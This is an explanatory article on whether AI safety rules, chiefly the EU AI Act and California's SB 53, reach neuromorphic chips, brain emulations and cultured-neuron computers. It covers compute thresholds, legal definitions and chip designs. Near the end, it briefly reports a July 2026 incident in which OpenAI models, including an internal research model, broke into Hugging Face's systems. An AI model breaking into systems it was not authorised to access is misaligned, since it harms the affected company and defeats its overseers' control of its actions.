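# Should AI safety governance extend to neuroscience and brain-inspired computing?

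## What the question covers

Governments have begun to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) for safety, and have separately agreed guidance on devices that read or alter the brain. Several technologies do not fit neatly into either category. A neurotechnology is a device or procedure that measures or acts on a nervous system. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, uses headbands that pick up brain waves through the scalp as an example when explaining its guidance on neurotechnology. The guidance does not apply to a computer chip whose circuits imitate neurons, because the chip does not measure or act on a nervous system. AI law may cover the headband if software interprets the signals, and may cover the chip if somebody runs a sufficiently powerful model on it, but it may also cover neither.

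The chip is an example of brain-inspired computing, which means hardware or software whose design borrows from how brains work. Whether AI safety rules should extend to it depends partly on biology. Confusion tends to start there because biologists and engineers use "neuron" for quite different things.

### Neurons and their imitations

A biological neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. At rest, its inside is negatively charged relative to its outside. When enough input arrives, the charge briefly reverses, and the reversal travels down the cell's output fibre at up to several hundred miles per hour, according to BrainFacts' *Neuron Conversations* (2012). This pulse is called a spike, or action potential. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) gives its typical duration as one to two milliseconds, after which the cell resets. A small, constant leak drains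 the charge that inputs add, so inputs that arrive too far apart fade before they add up to a spike.

Neurons meet at tiny gaps called synapses. When a neuron fires, its electrical pulse releases chemicals that drift across the gap and bind to the next cell, which may then fire too. Synapses change strength with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity. In experiments on the rabbit hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, rapid, repeated activation made synapses stronger, and they stayed stronger. Queensland Brain Institute's *Long-term synaptic plasticity* compares this to turning up a volume control. Weakening is just as important, because without it synapses would reach a ceiling and the brain could learn nothing new, as Halber explains in *Storing Memories in Your Synapses*.

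The artificial neural networks behind chatbots are loosely based on this picture. They consist of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Each unit multiplies its input x by a weight w, adds a constant b, and passes the result through a fixed function f to produce y = f(wx + b), so the same input always gives the same output.

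A spiking neural network is closer to biology than an ordinary one. Its units communicate by brief pulses instead of continuous values, and each unit keeps a running total, called its potential. In the standard version, which *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025) compares with the ordinary unit, the potential shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step, the new input is added, and the unit fires once the total crosses a threshold. For example, if a unit keeps nine tenths of its potential at each step, fires at 1, and receives an input of 0.5 each time, its potential goes 0.5, 0.95, 1.36, and it fires on the third step. If it receives only one input of 0.5, its potential falls to 0.45, then 0.41, and so on, and it never fires.

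In a spiking network, the timing of inputs carries information, and there is little to compute when nothing happens. But spiking networks are hard to train. The usual training method relies on calculating how a slight change in a weight would change the output, and because a spike is all-or-nothing, a slight change usually has no effect. *NeuroTrain* (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways around this problem. Engineers can substitute a smooth approximation for the spike during training, or train an ordinary network and convert it. They can also use local rules, under which each connection changes according to nearby activity. The best-known local rule strengthens a connection when the sending unit fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. Local rules suit on-chip learning, in which a chip changes its own connection strengths while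 in use. Caviglia and colleagues add that most such methods are not claimed to be faithful models of the cortex.

### Four ways to borrow from a brain

Neuromorphic hardware means chips built on features of the brain, such as memory placed beside processing or computation triggered by events. A conventional computer instead moves data between a separate memory and processor, timed by a clock. Some engineers build neuromorphic chips to simulate large brain circuits for neuroscience, others to run machine learning on very little power. According to *Event-Based Vision at the Edge*, a review of the hardware, researchers tend not to define the term formally, and the review itself covers machines whose makers call them neuromorphic. That is adequate for a survey, but if a statute put duties on "neuromorphic chips", manufacturers would have a reason to change the label. The type of chip also doesn't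 determine what runs on it. NeuroBench, a shared set of tests for the field, covers both spiking networks and converted ordinary ones, on neuromorphic chips and on conventional processors.

A whole-brain emulation is a running computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain from a scan of it. Researchers would image the tissue finely enough to trace its neurons, assemble a connectome (a map of the neurons and their connections), and then add equations for how each neuron and synapse behaves, because the map alone can't be run. Medicine already has more modest models. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), the neuroscientist Viktor Jirsa describes "digital twins" that combine a patient's data to predict, for example, where in the brain seizures begin. Such a model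 can be useful to a surgeon even though it leaves out nearly everything else the brain does.

A brain-derived algorithm is a learning or control method taken from findings about the brain and run on any hardware. Read literally, the term covers most of modern AI, since speakers at the same workshop traced the brain's influence on machine learning from the perceptron, an early artificial neuron, to image-recognition networks. A rule covering all these methods would therefore apply to AI in general. The harder case is when someone turns a new finding, such as how animals learn from few examples, into a better training method.

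Living neural computers compute with cultured neurons connected to electrodes. The electrodes deliver input as electrical pulses and record the resulting spikes as output, and plasticity in the tissue partly replaces a training algorithm. Because the neurons are grown from a donor's or an animal's tissue, these devices raise questions about the material as well as the computation.

### What AI oversight tries to prevent

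Risk-based AI oversight imposes duties that grow with the harm an AI system or model could do. One risk is misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into computers or a novice using one to work towards a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. AI can also harm ordinary users by giving false advice that they act on or by creating a dependence that weakens their judgement. Bengio and colleagues also include disruption to the labour market, though this is harder to attribute to any one system.

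To apply heavier duties to riskier models, a regulator needs a way to identify them, preferably before release. One way is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra legal duties apply to a model. Training computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. This total is different from FLOP/s, which is the number of operations performed per second.

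Developers can estimate the total before they start. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number, such as a weight) and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Two go on producing the output and four on working out the correction. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP,

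which matches the figure for an example in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The European Union's line for models with "systemic risk", at 10²⁵ FLOP, is about 130 times higher.

The case for counting the operations used in training is that they give a rough proxy for a model's ability before anyone has tested it. As developers increase computation together with model size and data, a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly, and its practical abilities rise, though less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a compute threshold should serve as a filter that triggers testing and reporting, and that crossing it does not by itself show that a model is dangerous.

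A fixed threshold for training compute catches fewer of the models it was meant to catch as algorithms improve. Better algorithms have delivered gains equivalent to doubling the training compute about every nine months. A compute threshold can also miss small specialised models that are dangerous. When researchers set a drug-discovery tool called MegaSyn to look for toxic molecules instead, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

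Brain-inspired hardware adds another difficulty. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that FLOP thresholds don't apply to neuromorphic chips because these chips compute in sparse spikes. That seems right for a network that learns on the chip, but less convincing for one that engineers trained in the ordinary way and then converted to run on the chip, because the original training run still has a FLOP count.

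Regulators could instead define their target by capability. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) does this, covering models "at the frontier of capability" with no fixed threshold for parameters or compute. Such a definition suits an architecture-neutral rule, which depends on what a system can do or is used for, not how it is built. The rule would apply equally to a spiking network and a chatbot. But someone has to test the system to learn whether the rule applies, whereas a developer can calculate a FLOP total without testing.

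### What neuroethics tries to protect

Neuroethics covers both research and guidance on the ethical questions raised by measuring, altering and modelling brains. It usually starts from the case of one person using a device. Neural data (data about the structure or activity of a nervous system) may reveal things the person never chose to disclose, which is why neuroethicists speak of mental privacy. Consent is a concern even when nobody uses force. A lorry driver whose employer offers a fatigue-monitoring headband may not feel free to refuse it, and a child in a classroom is in an even weaker position to refuse.

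Devices that act on the brain as well as read it raise questions of identity. Electrodes deep in the brain can relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but stimulation can also affect mood and behaviour, and a patient or a spouse may wonder which changes are the patient's own. Research subjects also need protection. Jirsa mentions epilepsy patients who have electrodes temporarily in their brains so that doctors can locate their seizures, while researchers use the electrodes to collect data. These patients are there for treatment, and their consent to it does not cover the research.

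Different people built neuroethics and AI safety. Neuroethics took shape around 2002, when neuroscientists, bioethicists and lawyers met in San Francisco to map the field, and it inherited medicine's long concern with patients and volunteers. IT Edge News' *Ethics of neurotechnology* names Hervé Chneiweiss, a neuroscientist, and Nita Farahany, a law professor, as chairs of the experts who drafted UNESCO's guidance. International work on AI safety accelerated at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where governments commissioned the report that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, now chairs. Its contributors include people from organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities.

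Neuroethicists usually think first about the person attached to the machine, while AI safety researchers think about everyone the machine might affect. Neuroethics leaves out neuromorphic chips by default, because no patient is attached to them. Brain emulations and living neural computers are harder to classify, because both start from somebody's brain or cells and result in a machine that might be put to work.

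### Three questions in one

"Should AI safety governance extend to neuroscience and brain-inspired computing?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Present law may already apply to chips that keep learning from their surroundings. Kashif and colleagues argue that today's frameworks assume a network whose weights stay fixed for inspection and whose developers can list the training data, and that such a chip breaks both assumptions. This is a real problem for auditors, but it does not by itself put the chip outside the law, since a rule can fully apply to a device that nobody yet knows how to inspect. Auditors would then need a better test, which a new statute would not supply.

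A gap in the law should be filled only if the risk justifies it. A low-power heart monitor that adapts to its wearer may fall below every compute threshold and endanger hardly anyone except the wearer, whom medical-device rules are meant to protect. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. For technologies still largely in the laboratory, the danger of regulating too early looks at least as serious as the danger of waiting.

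The remaining question is whether to oversee neuroscience research itself or only the systems built from it. At the National Academies workshop, Jonathan Cohen, a neuroscientist at Princeton, predicted that computational work aiming at near-human intelligence would "fall increasingly within the crosshairs of regulatory concern", and asked for rules that would not inhibit it. Ankit Patel of Baylor College of Medicine said there that engineers no longer need insights from neuroscience experiments to build powerful models, only more data and processing power.

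Patel was arguing about research grants, but if the claim is right, policing brain experiments would do very little for AI safety. But Patel also said that the brain needs far less training data than today's models, and that people who build AI would like to know how it manages this. Finding out could reduce the computation needed for a capable model, which would weaken every compute threshold. People disagree about how likely that is, and about whether anyone could recognise such a finding before publication.

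### What to ask of each case

The cases differ too much for a single answer, but the same four questions apply to each: what existing rules cover, what the risk is, what a rule could measure, and who could enforce it.

UNESCO's guidance covers the headband, though Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that the guidance is not legally binding. The main risk is misuse of the wearer's data. An inspector can check what data leaves the device and whether the wearer agreed, and a national privacy regulator with the right powers could act on the findings.

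AI law covers a brain-inspired chip, if at all, through the model running on it, and most of the risk lies in that model too. NeuroBench reports accuracy, delay and energy use, which help a buyer choose a chip but don't indicate whether the system could help someone build a weapon. For enforcement, the World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibility according to each actor's actual control over models and their uses. A regulator can approach a chip's manufacturer or a model's developer, but it is much harder to say whom to approach about an algorithm that anyone can copy from a published paper.

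## The EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems mostly according to their use, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) followed in 2025 and covers only the largest models. Neither law mentions neuromorphic chips, brain emulations or cultured neurons, so whether it applies to them depends on its general definitions, and sometimes on a single word in those definitions.

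### What counts as an AI system

*Article 3* of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, pursues explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break this definition into seven elements. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how the Commission understands the law.

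Three examples are a chip running a spiking network that detects faults in a motor from its vibrations, a fruit fly brain simulation built from a connectome, and a dish of neurons that steers the paddle in a video game.

The chip and the simulation are machine-based because both consist of hardware and software. For the dish, the relevant text is paragraph 13 of the Commission's guidelines, first published in February 2025, which counts quantum computers as machine-based, along with "biological or organic systems so long as they provide computational capacity". The guidelines don't define computational capacity. A natural reading is that neurons in a toxicity test provide none, while the same neurons connected to a game provide some, so a culture's legal status could change with its use. Even without paragraph 13, a lawyer could argue that the dish is machine-based because the electrodes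 and the computer that decodes the spikes are machines.

The autonomy requirement excludes very few systems. A system meets it by producing an output that no human controls or exactly specifies, even if a human supplies every input, so all three examples meet it. The Commission adds that autonomy concerns a system's interaction with its environment and does not depend on the choice of technique or model architecture, which makes this part of the definition, at least, architecture-neutral.

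Under Article 3, an AI system "may" exhibit adaptiveness but doesn't have to, so chips with on-chip learning and chips with frozen weights can both qualify. The definition doesn't assume fixed weights, although Kashif and colleagues complain that current frameworks do, and the Commission expressly describes systems whose response to the same input changes with use. It is harder for a provider to show that a high-risk system still complies after it has changed. Article 3 treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A manufacturer that can predict how far a chip may learn could therefore assess that learning in advance.

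Objectives are the first criterion that the simulated fly might not meet. An objective can be explicit, such as a reward that developers encode, or implicit, such as a goal deduced from the system's behaviour. The motor chip has the explicit objective of reducing its errors, and the dish gets one from the feedback that experimenters give when the paddle misses. Nobody gave the simulated fly a goal, because its makers only copied a fly's wiring. The Commission also distinguishes a system's internal objectives from its provider's purpose for it, so the researchers' wish to understand fly vision doesn't count. If the simulation controls a virtual body that turns towards sugar, an observer could reasonably deduce that feeding is an implicit objective. A simulation that only reports which neurons fire provides much less evidence of an objective.

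Inference is the element most likely to exclude an emulation. The Commission calls it indispensable and lists two families of techniques that enable it. Machine learning systems learn from data how to achieve objectives, while logic- and knowledge-based systems use knowledge encoded by experts or a symbolic description of the task. The motor chip uses machine learning. The dish arguably does too, since its neurons change their connections in response to feedback, which resembles reinforcement learning, a method the guidelines describe as learning by trial and error.

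An emulation fits neither family well. Its connections are copied from a scan, which doesn't involve learning how to achieve anything. A connectome is a kind of encoded knowledge, but of a brain, and the guidelines are concerned with knowledge of a task. The Act's exclusion for systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons" doesn't cover the fly emulation either, because no person designed its wiring.

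The list of excluded systems in the Commission's guidelines adds to the doubt. It includes software that uses machine learning to estimate parameters for an established physics model, with weather forecasting as the example. A researcher who fits unknown synapse strengths to recordings and puts them into standard neuron equations is doing much the same thing. The list also includes systems intended solely for hypothesis testing, and testing hypotheses is much of what neuroscientists want a simulated fly for.

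Neither analogy is perfect. The Commission excludes the physics software because it does no more than "basic data processing", and its example of hypothesis testing is a statistical tool for checking survey data. One argument for including emulations is that a recital of the Act describes inference as covering the ability to derive models from data, and an emulation is derived from data. However, the scanning software does most of the deriving, and the finished emulation does none. On balance, an emulation probably counts as an AI system if it controls something, but probably not if a laboratory only uses it to answer questions.

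The requirement about outputs is easier to apply. The guidelines sort outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A fault alert is a prediction, a paddle movement is a decision, and the firing of a simulated neuron can be a prediction of what the real one would do. The output must also be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The Commission counts digital spaces and data flows as virtual environments, so a virtual fly in a virtual arena may be enough.

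The Commission excludes systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", regardless of what they are made of. If a simple formula could play the game as well as the neurons do, the dish would fall outside the law, but it could be covered again if its play improved beyond what such a formula could achieve.

### What duties follow, and when

The European Commission expects that makers of the vast majority of AI systems will have no duties under the AI Act. The Act bans a few practices, requires disclosure for a few kinds of system, such as chatbots, and imposes its main requirements on "high-risk" systems.

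A system can be high-risk because it serves a listed use, such as recruitment, border management or critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. Neither route depends on the type of chip. If the motor chip warns that a lift's brake is failing, it performs a safety function. If it only reduces the lift's electricity use, it does not. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that optimising performance is not a safety function.

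An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI narrowed the Act's definition of "safety component" and postponed the high-risk duties. The Official Journal of the European Union published it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 24 July 2026. Duties for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

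The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The AI requirements for a factory robot with a brain-inspired sensor will come through machinery law, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them. Mayer Brown notes that systems already in service when the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. For a chip that keeps learning, it isn't clear when learning counts as such a change.

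### General-purpose models

Regulating AI by its use works badly for a model with thousands of uses, so the Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately. Article 3 defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The definition excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release.

Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a test that developers can apply without running evaluations. A model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate either language, as text or speech, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly this much compute. The Commission's estimates for eight unnamed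 models of about that size ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission singles out language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is excluded because it does only one thing. A model of the weather or of physical systems trained with the same amount of computation is also excluded, because it produces none of the listed outputs and has a narrow purpose. A fly emulation resembles the physical-systems model and would be excluded however much computation went into it.

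An emulation of a human being who can talk, however, would generate language and show general ability. It might have almost no training compute, because its makers would have copied its knowledge from a brain. When the Commission assesses whether a model is general-purpose, it counts the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, so the heavy computation needed to run an emulation wouldn't count. The Commission could still treat the emulation as a general-purpose model, since a model below 10²³ FLOP qualifies if it exceptionally displays generality, but the developer couldn't tell from the training compute that the rules might apply.

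Heavier duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 51* presumes that these models have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which can be before training starts. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but it must supply evidence, and safeguards it has added don't count. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

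The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The consolidated text of July 2026 still contains the 2023 figure. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. These priorities do little to address brain-inspired computing, because criteria other than compute are most likely to catch an unusually efficient model.

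### Is a spike a floating-point operation?

Both European thresholds depend on the definition of a floating-point operation. *Article 3* defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes those numbers as a subset of the real numbers, typically represented on computers by an integer scaled by a power of a fixed base. For example, 0.15625 is 5 × 2⁻⁵, so a computer can store it as the pair 5 and −5. The scaling lets one format hold both very large and very small numbers, which is useful in training because the corrections to the weights may be tiny.

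Some neuromorphic chips use integers instead. In an ordinary network, each connection requires a multiplication and an addition. A spike is all-or-nothing, so the chip only has to add the connection's weight to the receiving unit's potential. If the weight and potential are both stored as integers, this is an integer addition.

An engineer would say that such an addition doesn't "involve" floating-point numbers, because floating point is a way of storing numbers and the chip doesn't use it. On that reading, a network could learn on the chip for years without accumulating any FLOP.

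The wording leaves room for a contrary argument. The definition describes floating-point numbers as a subset of the real numbers that computers "typically" represent in a certain way. The integer 5 belongs to that subset because it equals 5 × 2⁰, however a chip stores it. A lawyer could therefore argue that adding 5 to 7 is an operation on floating-point numbers even on a chip with no floating-point circuits.

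But this argument is too broad, because it would count every step of every counter in every program as a FLOP. The word "assignment" would also be too broad if taken literally, since computers copy numbers constantly, and the Commission's own rule of six operations per parameter per token ignores copying. The engineer's reading is probably right, which would leave a gap in the thresholds.

The European Commission's instructions for counting compute leave a gap for systems that don't use floating-point arithmetic. Providers must count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision", so operations on short floating-point numbers count as much as those on long ones. The instructions don't mention integers. They suggest two methods. The first multiplies the number of processors by their running time, the share of peak speed they achieve, and that peak speed in FLOP/s, which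 is zero for a chip with no floating-point circuits. The second counts the operations in each forward and backward pass through the network, but a network that learns by local rules has no backward pass. Providers may choose any method they judge accurate to within 30%, so a cooperative provider could count spikes and connections, while one that wanted to stay below the threshold could reasonably argue for reporting nothing.

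California's SB 53 avoids the problem by defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The same phrase and number appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (quoted in *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024), which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Under this wording, an integer addition counts as one operation whether or not a spike caused it. The total also includes operations from any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer.

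California's compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, though, and it triggers lighter duties. Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Even if integer operations are counted, sparse activity lowers the total. In a layer of 1,000 units, each with 1,000 inputs, an ordinary network performs a million multiplications and a million additions every time it uses the layer. If 5% of the inputs fire at a given step, a spiking chip performs 50,000 additions, plus a few thousand operations for the leak and the firing threshold. This is nearly forty times fewer operations, but a spiking network often needs several steps to process one input, which reduces the saving.

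All of these operations would count under SB 53, but the total would still be small. The threshold would therefore miss a model that legislators meant to cover if the network is as capable as the ordinary network, but it would work as intended if the network is proportionally weaker.

The question is mostly theoretical for now, because engineers often train spiking networks conventionally and convert them afterwards. It would become practical if someone trained a large language model on neuromorphic hardware from the start.

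### Designation below the threshold

In the EU, a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can still be subject to the heavier duties. Under *Article 51*, the Commission may designate a general-purpose model with capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. *Annex XIII* lists what the Commission must take into account, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training computation, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the model's reach in the market.

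Several of these criteria suit brain-inspired models better than a FLOP count does. Parameters correspond roughly to connections, which a chip's designer can count. Annex XIII also lets the Commission gauge training computation by its estimated cost, time or energy. Energy would be a poor guide because low consumption is the main selling point of neuromorphic hardware, so an official who relied on energy use would underrate these models.

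The benchmark criterion is more promising because it covers how readily a model adapts to new tasks, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use. The European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in assessing models that power AI agents. Recital 111 of the Act calls for an overall assessment, so a model with a low figure on one criterion can still be classified as posing systemic risk if it scores highly on the others.

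The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it couldn't designate a fly emulation or a narrow tool such as the molecule generator MegaSyn. The model must also rival the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as those improve. Developers must notify the Commission only of models above the threshold, so it depends on published results, its own inquiries and the scientific panel to learn about those below it.

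Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Brain-inspired computing could produce both, and the Commission could respond by lowering the compute threshold or adding a benchmark. It cannot use this power to change the definition of a floating-point operation in Article 3, so expressly counting integer operations would probably require another amendment by the Parliament and the Council.

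SB 53 has no designation route. State officials can recommend new definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The law also fits emulations badly, because a model counts as a foundation model only if it is trained on a broad data set and designed for generality of output. The makers of an emulation do not train it in that sense, and they copy a design that evolution produced.

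### Research and work before release

Most simulated brains and dishes of neurons are in laboratories, where the Act largely doesn't apply. Article 2(6), in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development, both commercial and academic, before a system goes on the market or into service. A company can therefore build a controller out of neurons and test it in the laboratory without duties under the Act until it sells the device or starts using it. This exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so the Act can apply earlier if the company runs them.

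The exemption in Article 2(6) covers only AI whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. A university's simulated fly is exempt while the university uses it for science. If a drone company uses the same simulation to steer aircraft, the simulation has a second purpose and this exemption no longer applies. The case of a firm that rents cultured neurons to laboratories by the hour is less clear, because the firm wants profit while its customers want scientific results. The wording doesn't limit the exemption to non-commercial research, so the firm has a good argument as long as all its customers are scientists. It would be wise to write that condition into its contracts.

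Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also apply to models that a company never releases. The article starts from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A laboratory that found a better training method in brain research and used the resulting model in its own business could therefore come under the Act before selling anything. Experiments on the model before that internal use would probably remain exempt.

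### Gaps by accident and by design

The AI Act can already apply to a spiking chip or a dish of neurons when someone puts it to a high-risk use, and both laws cover a large enough model trained in the ordinary way and then run on brain-inspired hardware. Some of the remaining gaps look like accidents of drafting. A model that learns through integer arithmetic can fall outside Europe's thresholds, though the Commission can still designate it. An emulated person could fall outside the thresholds in both laws, because they measure training computation and an emulation needs hardly any.

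These unintended gaps need different fixes. Adding California's words "integer or" to the European definition would make it cover integer arithmetic. Changing the units wouldn't help with an emulation because there is almost nothing to count, so a regulator would have to look at what the emulation can do.

Other omissions are deliberate, because legislators chose to protect scientific research and to leave narrow or low-risk systems mostly alone. The European Commission also tells providers that they needn't count computation that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. Suppose a team uses an enormous amount of computation to simulate the cortex, discovers a better learning rule and publishes it. The simulation doesn't count towards any model's computation total, and publishing the rule doesn't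 place a model on the market. The Act's requirements for general-purpose models become relevant only when somebody trains a model with the new rule.

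## Neuromorphic chips

Chips called "neuromorphic" differ so much that a rule that fails on one may work well on another. For example, Intel's Loihi 2 and IBM's NorthPole both place memory beside processing, but unlike NorthPole, Loihi 2 also computes with spikes and can change its own weights while in use.

### How Loihi 2 computes and learns

In *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), the researcher Oliver Rhodes explains that neuromorphic hardware saves energy by keeping information close to where the chip will use it, so it doesn't have to be moved as far, and by letting processors sleep until a spike arrives.

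A Loihi 2 chip has up to 128 small processing units, or cores. Each core holds up to 8,192 artificial neurons, which makes about a million per chip. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) reports a maximum of about 120 million synapses. The cores have no common clock and communicate by sending one another spikes.

*Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2* (2021) describes how a core processes spikes. When a spike arrives, the core looks up the weights of the spike's connections and adds them to running totals for the receiving neurons. At the next time step, each neuron updates its state from its total, and if it fires, the core sends a spike to the cores that hold its target neurons. The core does no lookup or addition for connections from neurons that haven't fired.

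Intel borrowed selectively from biology in designing its Loihi 2 chip, whose spikes can carry integers instead of being all-or-nothing. *The Intel Neuromorphic DNS Challenge* (2023) acknowledges that this feature has no biological motivation, but says it makes calculations faster and more precise with little overhead.

Loihi chips learn by local rules. *Online Few-shot Gesture Learning on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2020) gives the general form for the first-generation Loihi:

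new weight = old weight + Σₖ Cₖ × (Fₖ₁ × Fₖ₂ × …)

Each C is a constant that the programmer chooses. Each F is a value available at the connection, such as whether a neuron has just fired, or a "trace", a fading record of how recently it fired. Suppose a connection has a weight of 40 and the rule has a term with C = 4. The sending neuron fired a moment ago, so its trace is 0.6, and the receiving neuron fires now, which counts as 1. The weight rises by 4 × 0.6 × 1 = 2.4, to 42.4. A second term with C = −4 could lower the weight when the neurons fire in the opposite order.

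If the chip stores weights as whole numbers, it has to round 42.4. It does so at random, with a 60% chance of choosing 42 and a 40% chance of choosing 43, so that small changes aren't always lost. As a result, two identical chips can end up with different weights after identical inputs, which makes faults harder to reproduce.

Loihi 2 lets each receiving neuron supply its own additional factor, such as a reward signal. The change in the example goes ahead if the reward is 1 but not if it is 0. But learning is optional, and engineers often leave it off. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* describes a network that reconstructs images from a fixed set of patterns, using connections the researchers computed in advance.

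### What NorthPole took from the brain

NorthPole has 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory, all of it on the chip. It loads a neural network's weights once and keeps them there, whereas an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) repeatedly fetches them from memory outside the chip. If a model is too big for one NorthPole chip, engineers spread its layers over several, and each chip passes its results to the next.

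In *NorthPole* (2023), Modha, who led the chip's development, lists what the team took from the brain. The list includes many small cores working in parallel, memory close to computation, low-precision arithmetic, and separate internal wiring for short and long distances, but not spikes or learning. The cores follow a schedule set in advance, and Modha describes the chip as "designed for inference (not training)", meaning it runs finished models.

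| Feature | Loihi 2 | NorthPole |
|---|---|---|
| Memory beside processing | Yes | Yes |
| Computation triggered by spikes | Yes | No, the cores follow a fixed schedule |
| Learning on the chip | Available, often unused | No |
| Arithmetic | Integer and fixed-point | Mostly 8-, 4- and 2-bit integers, some 16-bit floating point |

Regulators can therefore treat NorthPole as an efficient machine for running conventional AI models. An inspector can read the weights before an operator loads them, and the weights do not change during use.

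### The largest machines

Intel's Hala Point, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024, holds 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, which has 960 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses. It uses about as much power as an electric kettle, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*.

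A German machine has a claim to the same title. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (April 2025) announced that the university's SpiNNcloud computer had gone into operation with 35,000 chips and over five million processor cores. In June 2026 the university was still calling it the world's largest supercomputer that works like a human brain. eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* puts its capacity at up to 5 billion neurons.

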